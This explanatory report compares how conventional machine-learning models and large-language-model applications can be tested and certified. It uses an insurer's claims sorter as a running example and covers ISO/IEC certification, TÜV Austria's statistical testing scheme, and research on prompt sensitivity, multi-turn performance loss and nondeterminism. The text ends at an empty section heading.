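# Testing and certifying applications built on large language models, compared with conventional machine learning

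## What is being tested and what a certificate says

Certification is an independent body's written statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Businesses have long sought certificates for food safety, energy management and information security, and certifiers have recently begun to offer them for artificial intelligence. Such a certificate is based on tests, audits or both, and its worth depends on exactly what they covered.

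The two broad types of AI product behave very differently under test. A conventional machine-learning model learns one task from examples and takes one fixed kind of input, such as photographs of parts for a defect detector or a row of figures about a borrower for a credit-risk model. A large language model (LLM) learns from very large amounts of text, produces text in reply to text, and can summarise, translate, classify or advise without retraining. Most people use an LLM through an LLM application, a product that a company builds by adding instructions, a document search, filters and ordinary software to the model. The established way of testing a conventional model assumes that the tester knows what the inputs will look like, but an LLM application accepts almost any text.

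### One task, two systems

Suppose an insurer wants to sort incoming motor claims into "pay" and "investigate". It could use a conventional classifier that takes twelve numbers for each claim, such as the sum claimed, the age of the car, the days between the start of the policy and the accident, and the number of earlier claims. To check the classifier, the insurer compares its answers with those on file for past claims. If an investigator closed the case as sound or fraudulent, the insurer has the right answer. Claims that went straight to payment never had that scrutiny, so some of the answers on file are guesses. At release, the insurer fixes the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the score above which a claim goes to an investigator. The same twelve numbers will therefore get the same answer in March and in October. The incoming claims can still change, for example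 because repair costs rise, a new fraud spreads, or the insurer starts selling policies in another country.

The developer builds the classifier from past claims. Some of them serve as training data: software adjusts the weights until the classifier's answers agree with the answers on file. Agreement on those claims proves little, since a model with enough weights can simply memorise them. The developer therefore keeps other past claims back as test data and runs the classifier on them only after finishing it. Generalisation is the model's performance on data that played no part in building it. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper from the Austrian testing company TÜV Austria, express the quantity that matters as an expected loss, which in short notation is

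R(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Here x is a claim, y the right answer, f(x) the classifier's answer and L the penalty for a mismatch. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the share of claims that the classifier will get wrong in use. Nobody can compute R directly, because the future claims do not exist yet. But if the classifier gets 40 of 1,000 test claims wrong, 4 per cent is a reasonable estimate of R, provided that the test claims and the future claims come independently from the same unchanging process. Statisticians call this the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed".

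The insurer could instead use an LLM application that reads the claimant's letter. It would probably rent the LLM from a supplier and assemble the rest. When a letter arrives, an input filter checks it, perhaps removing bank details. A document search then looks for relevant passages in the insurer's files, such as the terms of the policy. This technique is known as retrieval augmentation. As Schweighofer and colleagues describe it, software turns each document in advance into an embedding, a list of numbers that allows it to compare texts for similarity, and then picks the documents closest to the letter. The software adds these passages to the developer's instructions (often called the system prompt), which describe the job, list the signs of fraud and prescribe the form of the answer. The LLM reads all of this and writes a reply, which an output filter checks before anyone acts on it.

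The LLM's context is everything it receives before it answers: the developer's instructions, the letter, the retrieved passages and any earlier turns of the conversation. The LLM gets from its context much of what the classifier learned in training. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model adapts to a task from a description or a few examples in its input while its weights stay the same. An employee may therefore change how the application sorts claims by rewriting one sentence of the instructions, without training anything.

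The input to this system is whatever claimants choose to write. A letter may be two lines or ten pages long, may be in Polish, may digress into a dispute with a neighbour, and may contain a sentence asking the system to approve the claim. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) at the Singapore government's technology agency call the space of possible prompts almost infinite. They conclude that nobody can give theoretical guarantees for an LLM's safety, and settle for a rough empirical assessment.

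Correctness is also harder to define, and how much harder depends on what the insurer asks for. If the application returns only "pay" or "investigate", the insurer can score it against old files, as it does the classifier. If it also explains its decision or drafts a reply to the claimant, many different texts would be acceptable, and no file contains a single right answer. Correctness also depends on the operator's own policy. Goh and colleagues give the example of a company whose refund chatbot should decline any conversation about self-harm for liability reasons. An automatic safety checker could pass a kind and harmless answer on that subject, although the company wanted no answer.

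At release, the insurer can fix the application's configuration, which consists of the model version (if the supplier allows it), the instructions, the settings, the filters and the document store. Even then, the same letter can produce different replies on different days, because an LLM usually chooses its words partly at random. The configuration also seldom stays fixed for long. The supplier may retire a model version, the legal department may upload new policy terms, or a developer may add a line to the instructions after a complaint.

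### Testing the model and testing the application

An insurer cannot simply rely on the tests that an LLM's supplier normally runs before release, because they cover the model rather than the application the insurer runs. Goh and colleagues observe that most safety tests examine the model alone, often under conditions unlike real use. One well-known benchmark, for example, uses multiple-choice questions. Another, HarmBench, acknowledges that filters matter but leaves them out of its measurements, probably because developers can combine them in so many ways. But what developers add to a model changes its behaviour. Goh and colleagues cite experiments in which document search made LLMs less safe, and others in which further training on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards.

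A model's test scores can understate or overstate how well an application built on it will behave. A model with a poor safety score may do no harm behind a strict filter and a login page. An excellent model will misjudge an insurance claim if the application's search retrieves last year's policy terms. Goh and colleagues therefore test the whole application as a black box, sending it prompts and judging the outputs. They warn that this complements the model developer's own safety tests but cannot replace them.

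Such an end-to-end test shows that something went wrong but not where. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and communications authority (IMDA), pairs it with component tests, which examine one part at a time. If the application wrongly approves a claim, a component test of the search can show whether it found the right policy terms. If the search did find them, the fault lies in the model, the instructions or the filters. Component tests cannot replace the end-to-end test, because parts that work well alone may still work badly together.

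### Four things an outside body can attest

The vocabulary of certification comes from ISO and IEC, two organisations that write international standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines its subject as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. The object assessed can be almost anything, including a product, a process, a system, a claim, a person or an organisation. The name of the result depends on who makes the statement that the requirements are met. An insurer that tests its own claims sorter and announces that it meets the requirements has made a declaration, even if it hired a consultant who works under its control. Certification must come from a third party, a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier or a laboratory is competent, impartial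 and consistent in specific kinds of work. The European Union's AI Act legally requires conformity assessment for AI systems that it classes as high-risk.

For the claims sorter, an outside body could attest to the product's measured behaviour, the process that produced it, the insurer's management system or the competence of whoever did the testing.

A certifier attests to a system's behaviour by running claims through it and counting the errors. TÜV Austria does this for conventional models, testing a random sample against a threshold set in advance. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the certificate confirms that a system meets the requirements in TÜV Austria's own catalogue, but it is not part of an accredited scheme.

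A certifier attesting to the process examines how the insurer built the system: where the past claims came from, who labelled them, whether another team could repeat the training, and who approved changes to the instructions. Good records make mistakes easier to find, but a careful team may still end up with a classifier that misses most frauds because the twelve fields lack the information needed to detect them. It is also possible for a careless team to get an accurate classifier by luck and be unable to reproduce it a year later.

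An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives and procedures by which an organisation runs its work with AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets the requirements for one, and an organisation that meets them can obtain a certificate. The certificate does not cover the organisation's products. ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology* (2025), the companion standard for certifiers, requires them to state on each certificate that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Product certification falls under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, though a certifier working under that standard may use an existing 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks. The "organisation" certified under 42001 may be a single department of a larger one, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

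The same limit applies to ISO 9001, the much older standard for quality management. ISO and IAF, which was until recently the international forum of accreditation bodies, clarified that ISO 9001 sets requirements for an organisation's quality management system but not for its products. A management system can work exactly as designed while the product performs badly. For example, the insurer's risk committee might meet every quarter, record that the claims sorter wrongly flags one honest claimant in ten, and accept the risk.

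Announcements do not always keep these things apart. Salesforce told customers that it had achieved "ISO 42001 accreditation" for three named products, including its AI agent platform Agentforce. ISO's term for this is certification, and under 42001 an auditor certifies the management system within which a company develops and runs such products. The announcement does call 42001 a management standard, but a hurried buyer could easily mistake the certification for a test result.

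Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, was more exact, announcing accredited certification for its "AI management system". The ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States accredited the certifier, Schellman, which then certified Anthropic. An insurer that built its claims sorter on Claude could not learn from the certificate how often the sorter makes mistakes.

Accreditation at the top of such a chain confirms that the certifier is competent, but only for particular work. When UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the standards company BSI, it confirmed that BSI could audit AI management systems. Under the 42006 standard, an auditor needs at least four years of practical work in IT or data protection, at least one year of work with AI systems, and training and experience in auditing. Measuring a classifier's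 error rate is a different skill. *Why use an Accredited Laboratory?*, a 2015 brochure from ILAC, the international association of laboratory accreditors, makes a similar distinction. Accreditation under the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 evaluates a laboratory's technical competence, which an ISO 9001 certificate does not specifically do, though customers should still check which tests the accreditation covers. A tester's competence is also not evidence that the product is good, since a competent tester may find that it fails. Accreditation for testing LLM applications is still being developed; in Singapore, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) listed an accreditation framework for testing among the next steps.

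It is no accident that management certificates arrived first. Schweighofer and colleagues report that the accredited schemes in existence in September 2025 dealt mainly with management practices or with single aspects of performance, because the technical questions were still a matter of research. Three of those questions determine how far the insurer could test and certify its letter-reading application in the way it would the classifier:

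1. Can anyone define the inputs and draw a random sample of them? The insurer has an archive of old letters, but claimants may write differently once they know that a machine reads them.
2. Does a test result still hold when the prompt or the rest of the context changes? The classifier has no instructions to edit and no documents to retrieve, so for it the question hardly arises.
3. To what object does the certificate attach? It could be the LLM, the application in one fixed configuration, the application through all its later changes, or the company that runs it.

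## TÜV Austria's certificate for conventional machine-learning models

TÜV Austria began work on its certificate for conventional models in 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first audit catalogue, with about 200 requirements on software security, data and modelling, ethics and data protection. The catalogue applied only to supervised learning, in which a developer trains a model on examples with known answers. It also sorted uses into four levels by the worst consequence of a failure and covered only the lower two, where a failure could cause at most limited, temporary injury.

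An audit begins when the developers compare their system with the requirements. The auditors then agree on the scope, read the documentation, interview the people responsible, and inspect test reports and other records. A certificate lasts three years, with a check every year and after any major change. It applies to one trained model, which the developer may not alter afterwards. Even a small update requires a further audit, though usually a shorter one.

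The 2021 catalogue already required a representative test set. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) made the test the core of the assessment in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a paper critical of the draft EU AI Act. They argued that nobody can predict by analysis how a network with millions of weights will behave, since it may fail on an input that lies among three or four it handles correctly. Its quality therefore has to be measured on a random sample, much as researchers measure the effect of a drug in a randomised trial. An assessor needs a definition of the application domain that makes random sampling possible, minimum performance requirements that reflect the acceptable risk, and a valid statistical test on independent samples from the domain. The second edition of the catalogue, which Schweighofer and colleagues describe, rests on these three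 elements.

### The application domain and the sampling rule

The application domain is the population of inputs for which a system is meant to work. Schweighofer and colleagues require a "stochastic application domain definition", which describes the operating context, states the technical requirements for the inputs, and gives a procedure for drawing independent samples. "Stochastic" refers to the sampling procedure, which determines how often each kind of input should appear in a test.

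Their example is a system that checks for scratches in the paint of metal parts, which a certain type of machine makes at several sites in Austria. The operating context is that type of machine at those sites, and the technical requirements include the size and colour of the parts and the resolution of the photographs. A company that owns such a machine can tell from these two descriptions whether the system applies to its parts. To find out whether the system is good enough, the company must also know how the testers chose the parts on which they measured accuracy.

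Suppose that 80 per cent of the parts are blue and 20 per cent are red. The overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

accuracy = (share of blue × accuracy on blue) + (share of red × accuracy on red)

If the testers take parts at random from production, a system that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 per cent. If they take equal numbers of each colour, the same system scores 50 per cent. To reach 80 per cent on the equal sample, it would have to judge at least 60 per cent of the red parts correctly, even if it made no mistakes on blue ones.

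Both rules are legitimate. A random sample from production estimates how often the system will be right on that production line. Testing equal numbers of each colour is a better check that the system works on both, but it may give red parts too much weight if they are very rare. The 80 per cent figure means little to a buyer who does not know which rule the testers followed, and it could badly mislead a factory that paints everything red.

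Nobody has a formula for the probability of every possible photograph of painted metal, so Nessler and colleagues instead describe in words how one could gather one random sample at a time. Because words can be vague, the description must be clear enough for well-informed outsiders to understand it in the same way. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow the idea of an "average informed user" from product liability law, where courts judge labels and instructions by what a hypothetical average consumer would expect. Similarly, the true application domain is what reasonably informed people collectively understand the definition to mean.

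This works as long as those people mostly agree. An engineer and a quality inspector would probably agree about nearly every photograph from the paint line, and a dispute over one purple part would barely change the measured accuracy. If they disagreed about a third of the inputs, the measured accuracy would depend on whose interpretation the tester had followed, and appealing to the average user would not fix that.

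### Thresholds that come from the risks

A minimum performance requirement is a measurable threshold that the system must meet. Developers derive it from the business case, legal duties and a risk analysis. Nessler and colleagues point out that this reverses usual engineering practice, in which the risk analysis takes the likelihood of a failure as given. With a learned model, the developer decides how often a failure may happen, and that figure becomes the model's target. For the paint line, the developer would decide how many scratched parts may reach a customer before the cost becomes unacceptable.

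The auditors check whether the developer's measures suit the task before they look at the results, because the choice of measure matters as much as the score. Winter and colleagues imagine a test for an illness that 100 out of 10,000 patients have. A model that declares everyone healthy would be right in 99 per cent of cases but would find none of the ill patients. A sensible requirement would limit the miss rate, the share of ill patients whom the model overlooks.

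Fairness can have thresholds too, but only after someone has chosen a definition. One common definition requires that two groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate, while another requires equal rates only among people who deserve a favourable decision. Schweighofer and colleagues note that a model generally cannot satisfy all the common definitions at once. The auditors make a qualitative judgement about qualities that are hard to quantify, such as a user's ability to intervene in time.

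### The statistical test

A system can do well in a test by luck, because the tester happened to draw easy cases. To allow for this, the tester starts from the assumption that the system is not good enough and asks how surprising the result would then be. Suppose the requirement is an accuracy of 0.90 and the system gets 94 out of 100 test parts right. If its true accuracy were only 0.90, the probability of 94 or more correct answers would be

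p = Σ C(100, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(100−k), summed from k = 94 to k = 100, which gives 0.117

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from 100. A system that only just reaches 0.90 would do this well more than one time in nine. That exceeds the tolerable risk of a false pass, which the tester has fixed in advance, usually at 0.05, so the system fails. With 188 correct answers out of 200, the observed accuracy is again 94 per cent, but the probability falls to 0.032 and the system passes. With a sample of 100, it would have needed 96 correct answers to pass.

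Failing does not prove that a system is bad. A system with a true accuracy of 94 per cent would pass this test only about 28 per cent of the time with 100 parts, and about 58 per cent with 200. A provider who is confident in a product should therefore want a large test set, although gathering and labelling one may be expensive. Nessler and colleagues regard the effort as unavoidable for many applications, but they allow some artificial samples, or extra samples from critical regions, if the developer can justify the adjustment mathematically.

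Most systems have to meet several requirements, and testers often check them all on one dataset. Each test has its own risk of a false pass. If a system barely misses ten requirements and the ten tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerable risk by the number of tests, so each of the ten must reach 0.005 instead of 0.05. This keeps the overall risk below 5 per cent even if the tests are not independent, but it also fails more good systems. With two requirements, each test must reach 0.025, and the 188 correct answers out of 200 are no longer enough.

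If a certificate requires a system to pass every requirement, one lucky result does not secure it. Luck is a greater risk when a single success is enough, for example if a developer keeps retraining and retesting a failed model until some version passes. Over twenty versions that all sit just at the threshold, the chance of at least one false pass is about 64 per cent.

The same problem arises when a developer retrains a certified model. The original result holds only for the weights that the tester examined, so the new version needs a new test. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to limit the accumulated risk. In fixed-sequence testing, each version is tested at the full 0.05, but after the first failure no later version can pass. The fallback procedure divides the 0.05 among the planned versions in advance and, when a version passes, adds its share to the next version's. If the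 first version has 0.025 and the second 0.015, the second has a limit of 0.04 if the first passes and 0.015 if it fails. They describe this part of their work as continuing research.

All of these calculations are valid only if the developers have no information about the test samples. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject a fixed official test set for certification. Researchers use such sets to compare methods, but once money depends on the result, information about the set will leak into training. The tester should instead draw new samples after training has ended. For uses in the second risk level, the 2021 catalogue also requires a field test under realistic conditions with entirely new data.

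### What the auditors found

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical faults from audits of systems in production, but do not report how often each one occurred. Some developers had skipped the statistical tests or used test sets too small to support their claims.

Many of the faults involve data leakage, which occurs when a model gains information in development that it will not have in use. In some audited projects, images from one video sequence were in both the training data and the test data. In a published case, the developers of a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from only 30,805 patients. Images of the same patients therefore appeared in both the training and test data, and the model could recognise features of individual patients. When the developers later separated the data by patient, performance dropped. Winter and colleagues describe a competition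 on classifying recordings of marine animals, in which one team reached almost 100 per cent accuracy using only the length, time stamps and order of the audio files.

Other developers had defined the domain poorly. The data for one kind of system came only from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although the system was meant to operate throughout Europe. In other projects, developers had imitated some operating conditions with image filters instead of taking photographs under them, so neither the training nor the test covered the real conditions.

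The auditors also met systems whose operators did not watch for drift, a change in the inputs or in the right answers after release. Operators often cannot measure accuracy directly, because finding the right answers is the expensive work that the system was meant to replace. They can still monitor the inputs. Schweighofer and colleagues justify this with a theorem:

| err_p(f) − err_q(f) | ≤ d(p, q)

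Here err is the average error of the model f, p is the distribution of inputs in the original test, and q is the distribution now. The distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any set of inputs. If the paint line moves from 80 per cent blue parts to 50 per cent and nothing else changes, d is 0.30, so accuracy can fall by at most 30 percentage points. It would fall by that much if the detector were right on every blue part and wrong on every red one. It would not fall at all if the detector were equally accurate on both colours. A shift in the inputs is therefore a reason to check a fresh labelled sample. The theorem assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same. If the factory tightened its definition of a scratch, monitoring the photographs would not detect the change, because they would look the same as before.

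Random sampling from the domain also leaves out inputs from outside it. The catalogue requires developers to describe abnormal situations, collect test data for each, and show that the system detects them and falls back on a safe procedure. Deliberate attacks need separate tests. An attacker may make a change to an image that a person cannot see but that causes the model to give a wrong answer, and a random sample of ordinary photographs is unlikely to contain such an image.

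### Limits of the scheme

The certificate does not establish compliance with the EU AI Act. The scheme is unaccredited and is not the notified assessment the Act provides for, though Schweighofer and colleagues expect it to meet the coming standards. It remained restricted to supervised learning after the second edition appeared. In March 2026, TÜV AUSTRIA still stated this restriction on *Solution*, its product page for the certificate, and promised that other kinds of model would follow.

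Outsiders can study the method but cannot repeat a full audit. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) report in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* that the complete catalogue is not public, so other auditors cannot use it directly to certify a model. When they attempted a trial certification of an open-source system for recognising emotions, they worked mainly with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The main accounts of the TÜV Austria scheme come from its own developers, who do not report how certified systems performed in later use. Anyone can check the statistical reasoning, but there is no comparable evidence for the certificate's practical benefit.

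### Where an LLM application may break the assumptions

The domain definition assumes that inputs arise independently of the system. A machine produces the same metal parts whatever the scratch detector's results. Nessler and colleagues noted that this assumption fails for chat assistants, because users write whatever they like and reword the prompt if an answer disappoints them, in effect searching the model for a particular output. Nessler and colleagues still consider typical first prompts a possible domain for certification. A tester can sample such prompts and count the good answers, but the results do not predict what a determined user could extract. The letters to the insurer's claims sorter fall between these two cases. A claimant usually sends one letter and never sees the model's reply, so the letter resembles a first prompt, but claimants can learn from refusals and from one another.

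Minimum performance requirements depend on a known use, risks that can be listed and answers that can be marked right or wrong. An LLM on its own has no single use on which to base thresholds, and Schweighofer and colleagues leave general models without a specific intended use to future work. The claims sorter has a specific use, so the insurer can set a limit on the share of honest claimants it wrongly flags. If the application also writes to claimants, the insurer must consider invented policy terms, unauthorised promises of payment and leaks of other customers' details. Each needs a definition, a threshold and a judge, whose mistakes will affect the result. Adding requirements also makes the test harder to pass. In a test of 200 letters with a 90 per cent threshold, the application would need 188 acceptable letters to pass a single requirement, but 191 on each of ten requirements with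 the Bonferroni correction.

The statistical test assumes a fixed system and samples that had no influence on it. Winter and colleagues relied on the fact that a conventional model always gives the same output for the same input. An LLM chooses its words partly at random, but the insurer can still estimate the share of acceptable replies by scoring one reply to each randomly drawn letter. Changes to the configuration are a more serious problem, because experiments on prompts have found that a reworded instruction can alter the answers. Test data can also leak into development more easily. If an employee reads the letters that the application got wrong and rewrites the instructions to correct them, those letters have become development data and the insurer needs new ones for the test. The insurer also cannot normally inspect the data on which its supplier trained the LLM, so it cannot rule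 out that those data included a test text taken from the internet. Winter and colleagues held that certification is impossible without access to a model's internal states. The later method of random sampling needs only inputs and outputs, so an insurer that rents its LLM can still measure errors, but it will have more difficulty tracing their causes or showing that the test samples had not influenced the system.

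## Experiments on how prompts and context change a language model's answers

An LLM writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. The conversion is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all tokens j

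Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose the insurer's claims sorter is about to write its verdict. "Pay" has a score of 2, "investigate" has a score of 1, and all other tokens have far lower scores. At a temperature of 1 the sorter writes "pay" in 73 per cent of runs, and at 0.5 in 88 per cent. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

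The scores depend on the whole context, including colons and empty lines in the instructions as well as facts such as the date of the accident. Nothing in the model's design guarantees that such formatting details will have only a small effect. If a reworded instruction raised the score of "investigate" from 1 to 2.2, the share of "pay" would fall to 45 per cent at a temperature of 1, and at temperature zero every run would switch to "investigate". If the score of "pay" had been much higher, the same rewording would have made almost no difference. The effect of wording therefore depends on how often a system's leading answers have similar scores, which only experiments can show.

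### Prompt formats and the scoring of answers

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only prompt details that should not affect meaning, such as capitalization, line breaks, the punctuation after the word "Passage", and whether answer options had letters or numerals. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats, drew ten for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, and recorded the spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. For the open models LLaMA-2 and Falcon, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points and the largest was 76, on one task with LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points. Larger models and additional examples in the prompt did not remove the effect. A format that suited one model often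 did badly with another, so a tester could not solve the problem by choosing a neutral format.

Those models are now several generations old, and the scoring method may have inflated the spread. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which of the permitted answers had the highest probability, without reading a full reply. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the reported sensitivity came from this kind of scoring. They ran seven models, including Gemma-2, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when an LLM judge, a second model that grades answers, compared each full reply with the correct answer.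 Probability scoring had marked many correct answers wrong because they came in an unexpected form. A rule-based scorer for mathematics that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the LLM judge's, so the remedy is careful scoring, whether or not it uses an LLM.

A model's average accuracy can stay stable across wordings even when its individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions from each benchmark in all twelve wordings. For 73 per cent of the questions, the verdict was the same every time. For the rest, at least one wording changed a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the verdict stayed the same for only 52 per cent. Errors that a new wording introduces can cancel out errors that it removes, so an insurer that looks only at overall accuracy would miss changes that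 the affected claimants would notice.

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited small open models. Measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge first fell from 71–90 per cent to 10–20 per cent when the prompt asked the models to reason before answering. Their program had looked for the answer letter at the very start of the reply or of its last line, and a different scorer repaired most of the loss. In two tests of classifying short texts, moving the instruction ahead of the text, instead of keeping it next to the question, lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 percentage points across all five main models. The same change made little difference on longer reasoning questions. They suggest that a model may take a short, separate text as something to continue rather than classify, but did not test this explanation.

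### How much sensitivity remains in newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made harmless changes to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. In a sample they checked, 99.8 per cent of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer them. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, from the most damaging change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

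| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words and similar errors | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the edges | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, as it does in many test pipelines, so the figures may overstate its sensitivity at higher reasoning settings. Reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under three kinds of word-level change, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. An LLM wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues caution that it may have made the language more uniform and easier to process. Real users make typos and leave out words, which were the changes that lowered scores most.

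Other measurements on well-defined questions found smaller effects. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested four wordings of the prompt for MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared four models' decisions on 262 questions before and after paraphrasing and found no statistically reliable shift. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models, including Anthropic's Fable, 175 questions 20 times each. Depending on the model, 71 to 94 per cent of the questions got compatible answers in all 20 runs. The study deliberately used clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, so a rambling claim letter could well produce less agreement.

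Wording can affect a model's answers more when the task is open-ended. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to describe a creature on another planet and scored how much the creature differed from life on Earth. Across six wordings of the request, the mean score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra. Each model gave only ten replies to each rewording, and the wordings were not perfectly equivalent, since one said that the creature had "evolved". Even so, the results suggest that an insurer needs to test more wordings when a model writes letters to claimants than when it chooses between "pay" and "investigate".

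### Conversations

A conversation adds the model's own earlier replies to the context. To measure the effect, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions came from six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising. A second LLM played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

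"LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation" compared how models perform when they receive an instruction all at once and when they receive it in pieces over a conversation. It tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each instruction, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance was 39 per cent lower in conversation than with the full instruction. Rewording the instructions to split them up explained little of this drop, since the models kept 95 per cent of their original performance when all the pieces came in a single message. The models had become less consistent rather than much less able: their score in a good run, defined as the 90th percentile for each instruction, fell by only 16 per cent, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models often guessed missing details, proposed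 a solution too early, and then relied on their own mistaken answer when the correct details arrived.

The effect is smaller in some newer models but has not disappeared. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and found losses, on a scale from 0 to 100, of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. To isolate the influence of the models' own words, they replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average. They rose by 22 points in tasks that required calls to software functions but fell by 13 points in programming, where the earlier replies apparently contained useful work. A developer therefore cannot solve the problem simply by deleting the model's earlier replies.

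Researchers disagree about why models perform worse in multi-turn conversation. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, and hold that the models' underlying ability is intact. The success of targeted training fits this view. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to match in conversation the answers they gave to complete instructions, and these models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-turn performance. Whatever the cause, a certifier needs to test conversations if the product holds them. Scores on complete instructions are a poor substitute, since the models that Li and colleagues found best on those instructions were not the ones whose performance fell least in conversation.

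*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems with document search on 750 questions. For some systems, much of the loss in performance appeared as soon as the question was turned into a list of conversational clues, before any second turn. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from patients' questions in real dialogues, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the third. Later questions may be harder, so the conversation may not account for the whole drop. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests LLMs that operate software tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7 per cent on the opening request to 68.6 per cent on the second follow-up. The LLM judge did not see the tool results from earlier requests, so some of the decline may be a scoring error.

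### Different replies at temperature zero

The same prompt can produce different replies even with the temperature set to zero, which should remove chance from the choice of tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this mainly to the way servers group requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, as does adding another 4. Adding the two fours first gives 1230 + 8, which rounds to 1240. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies with how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and may therefore change a user's reply.

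The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 replies included 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Once two replies differ by a single token, the model generates the rest of each from a different context, so they can diverge further. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation has a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice is close.

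When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the modified software took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26. An insurer could accept that slowdown if it runs an open model on its own servers, but if it rents a model, it is limited to what the supplier offers. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic", and *M-GATE* (2026) reports that some reasoning models do not accept the setting at all.

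Laban and Hayashi found that setting the temperature to zero reduced the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received a single instruction. In conversations, a gap of about 30 points remained even when the simulated user also ran at temperature zero. A small difference in an early reply can change what the user writes next.

### What the provider can hold fixed

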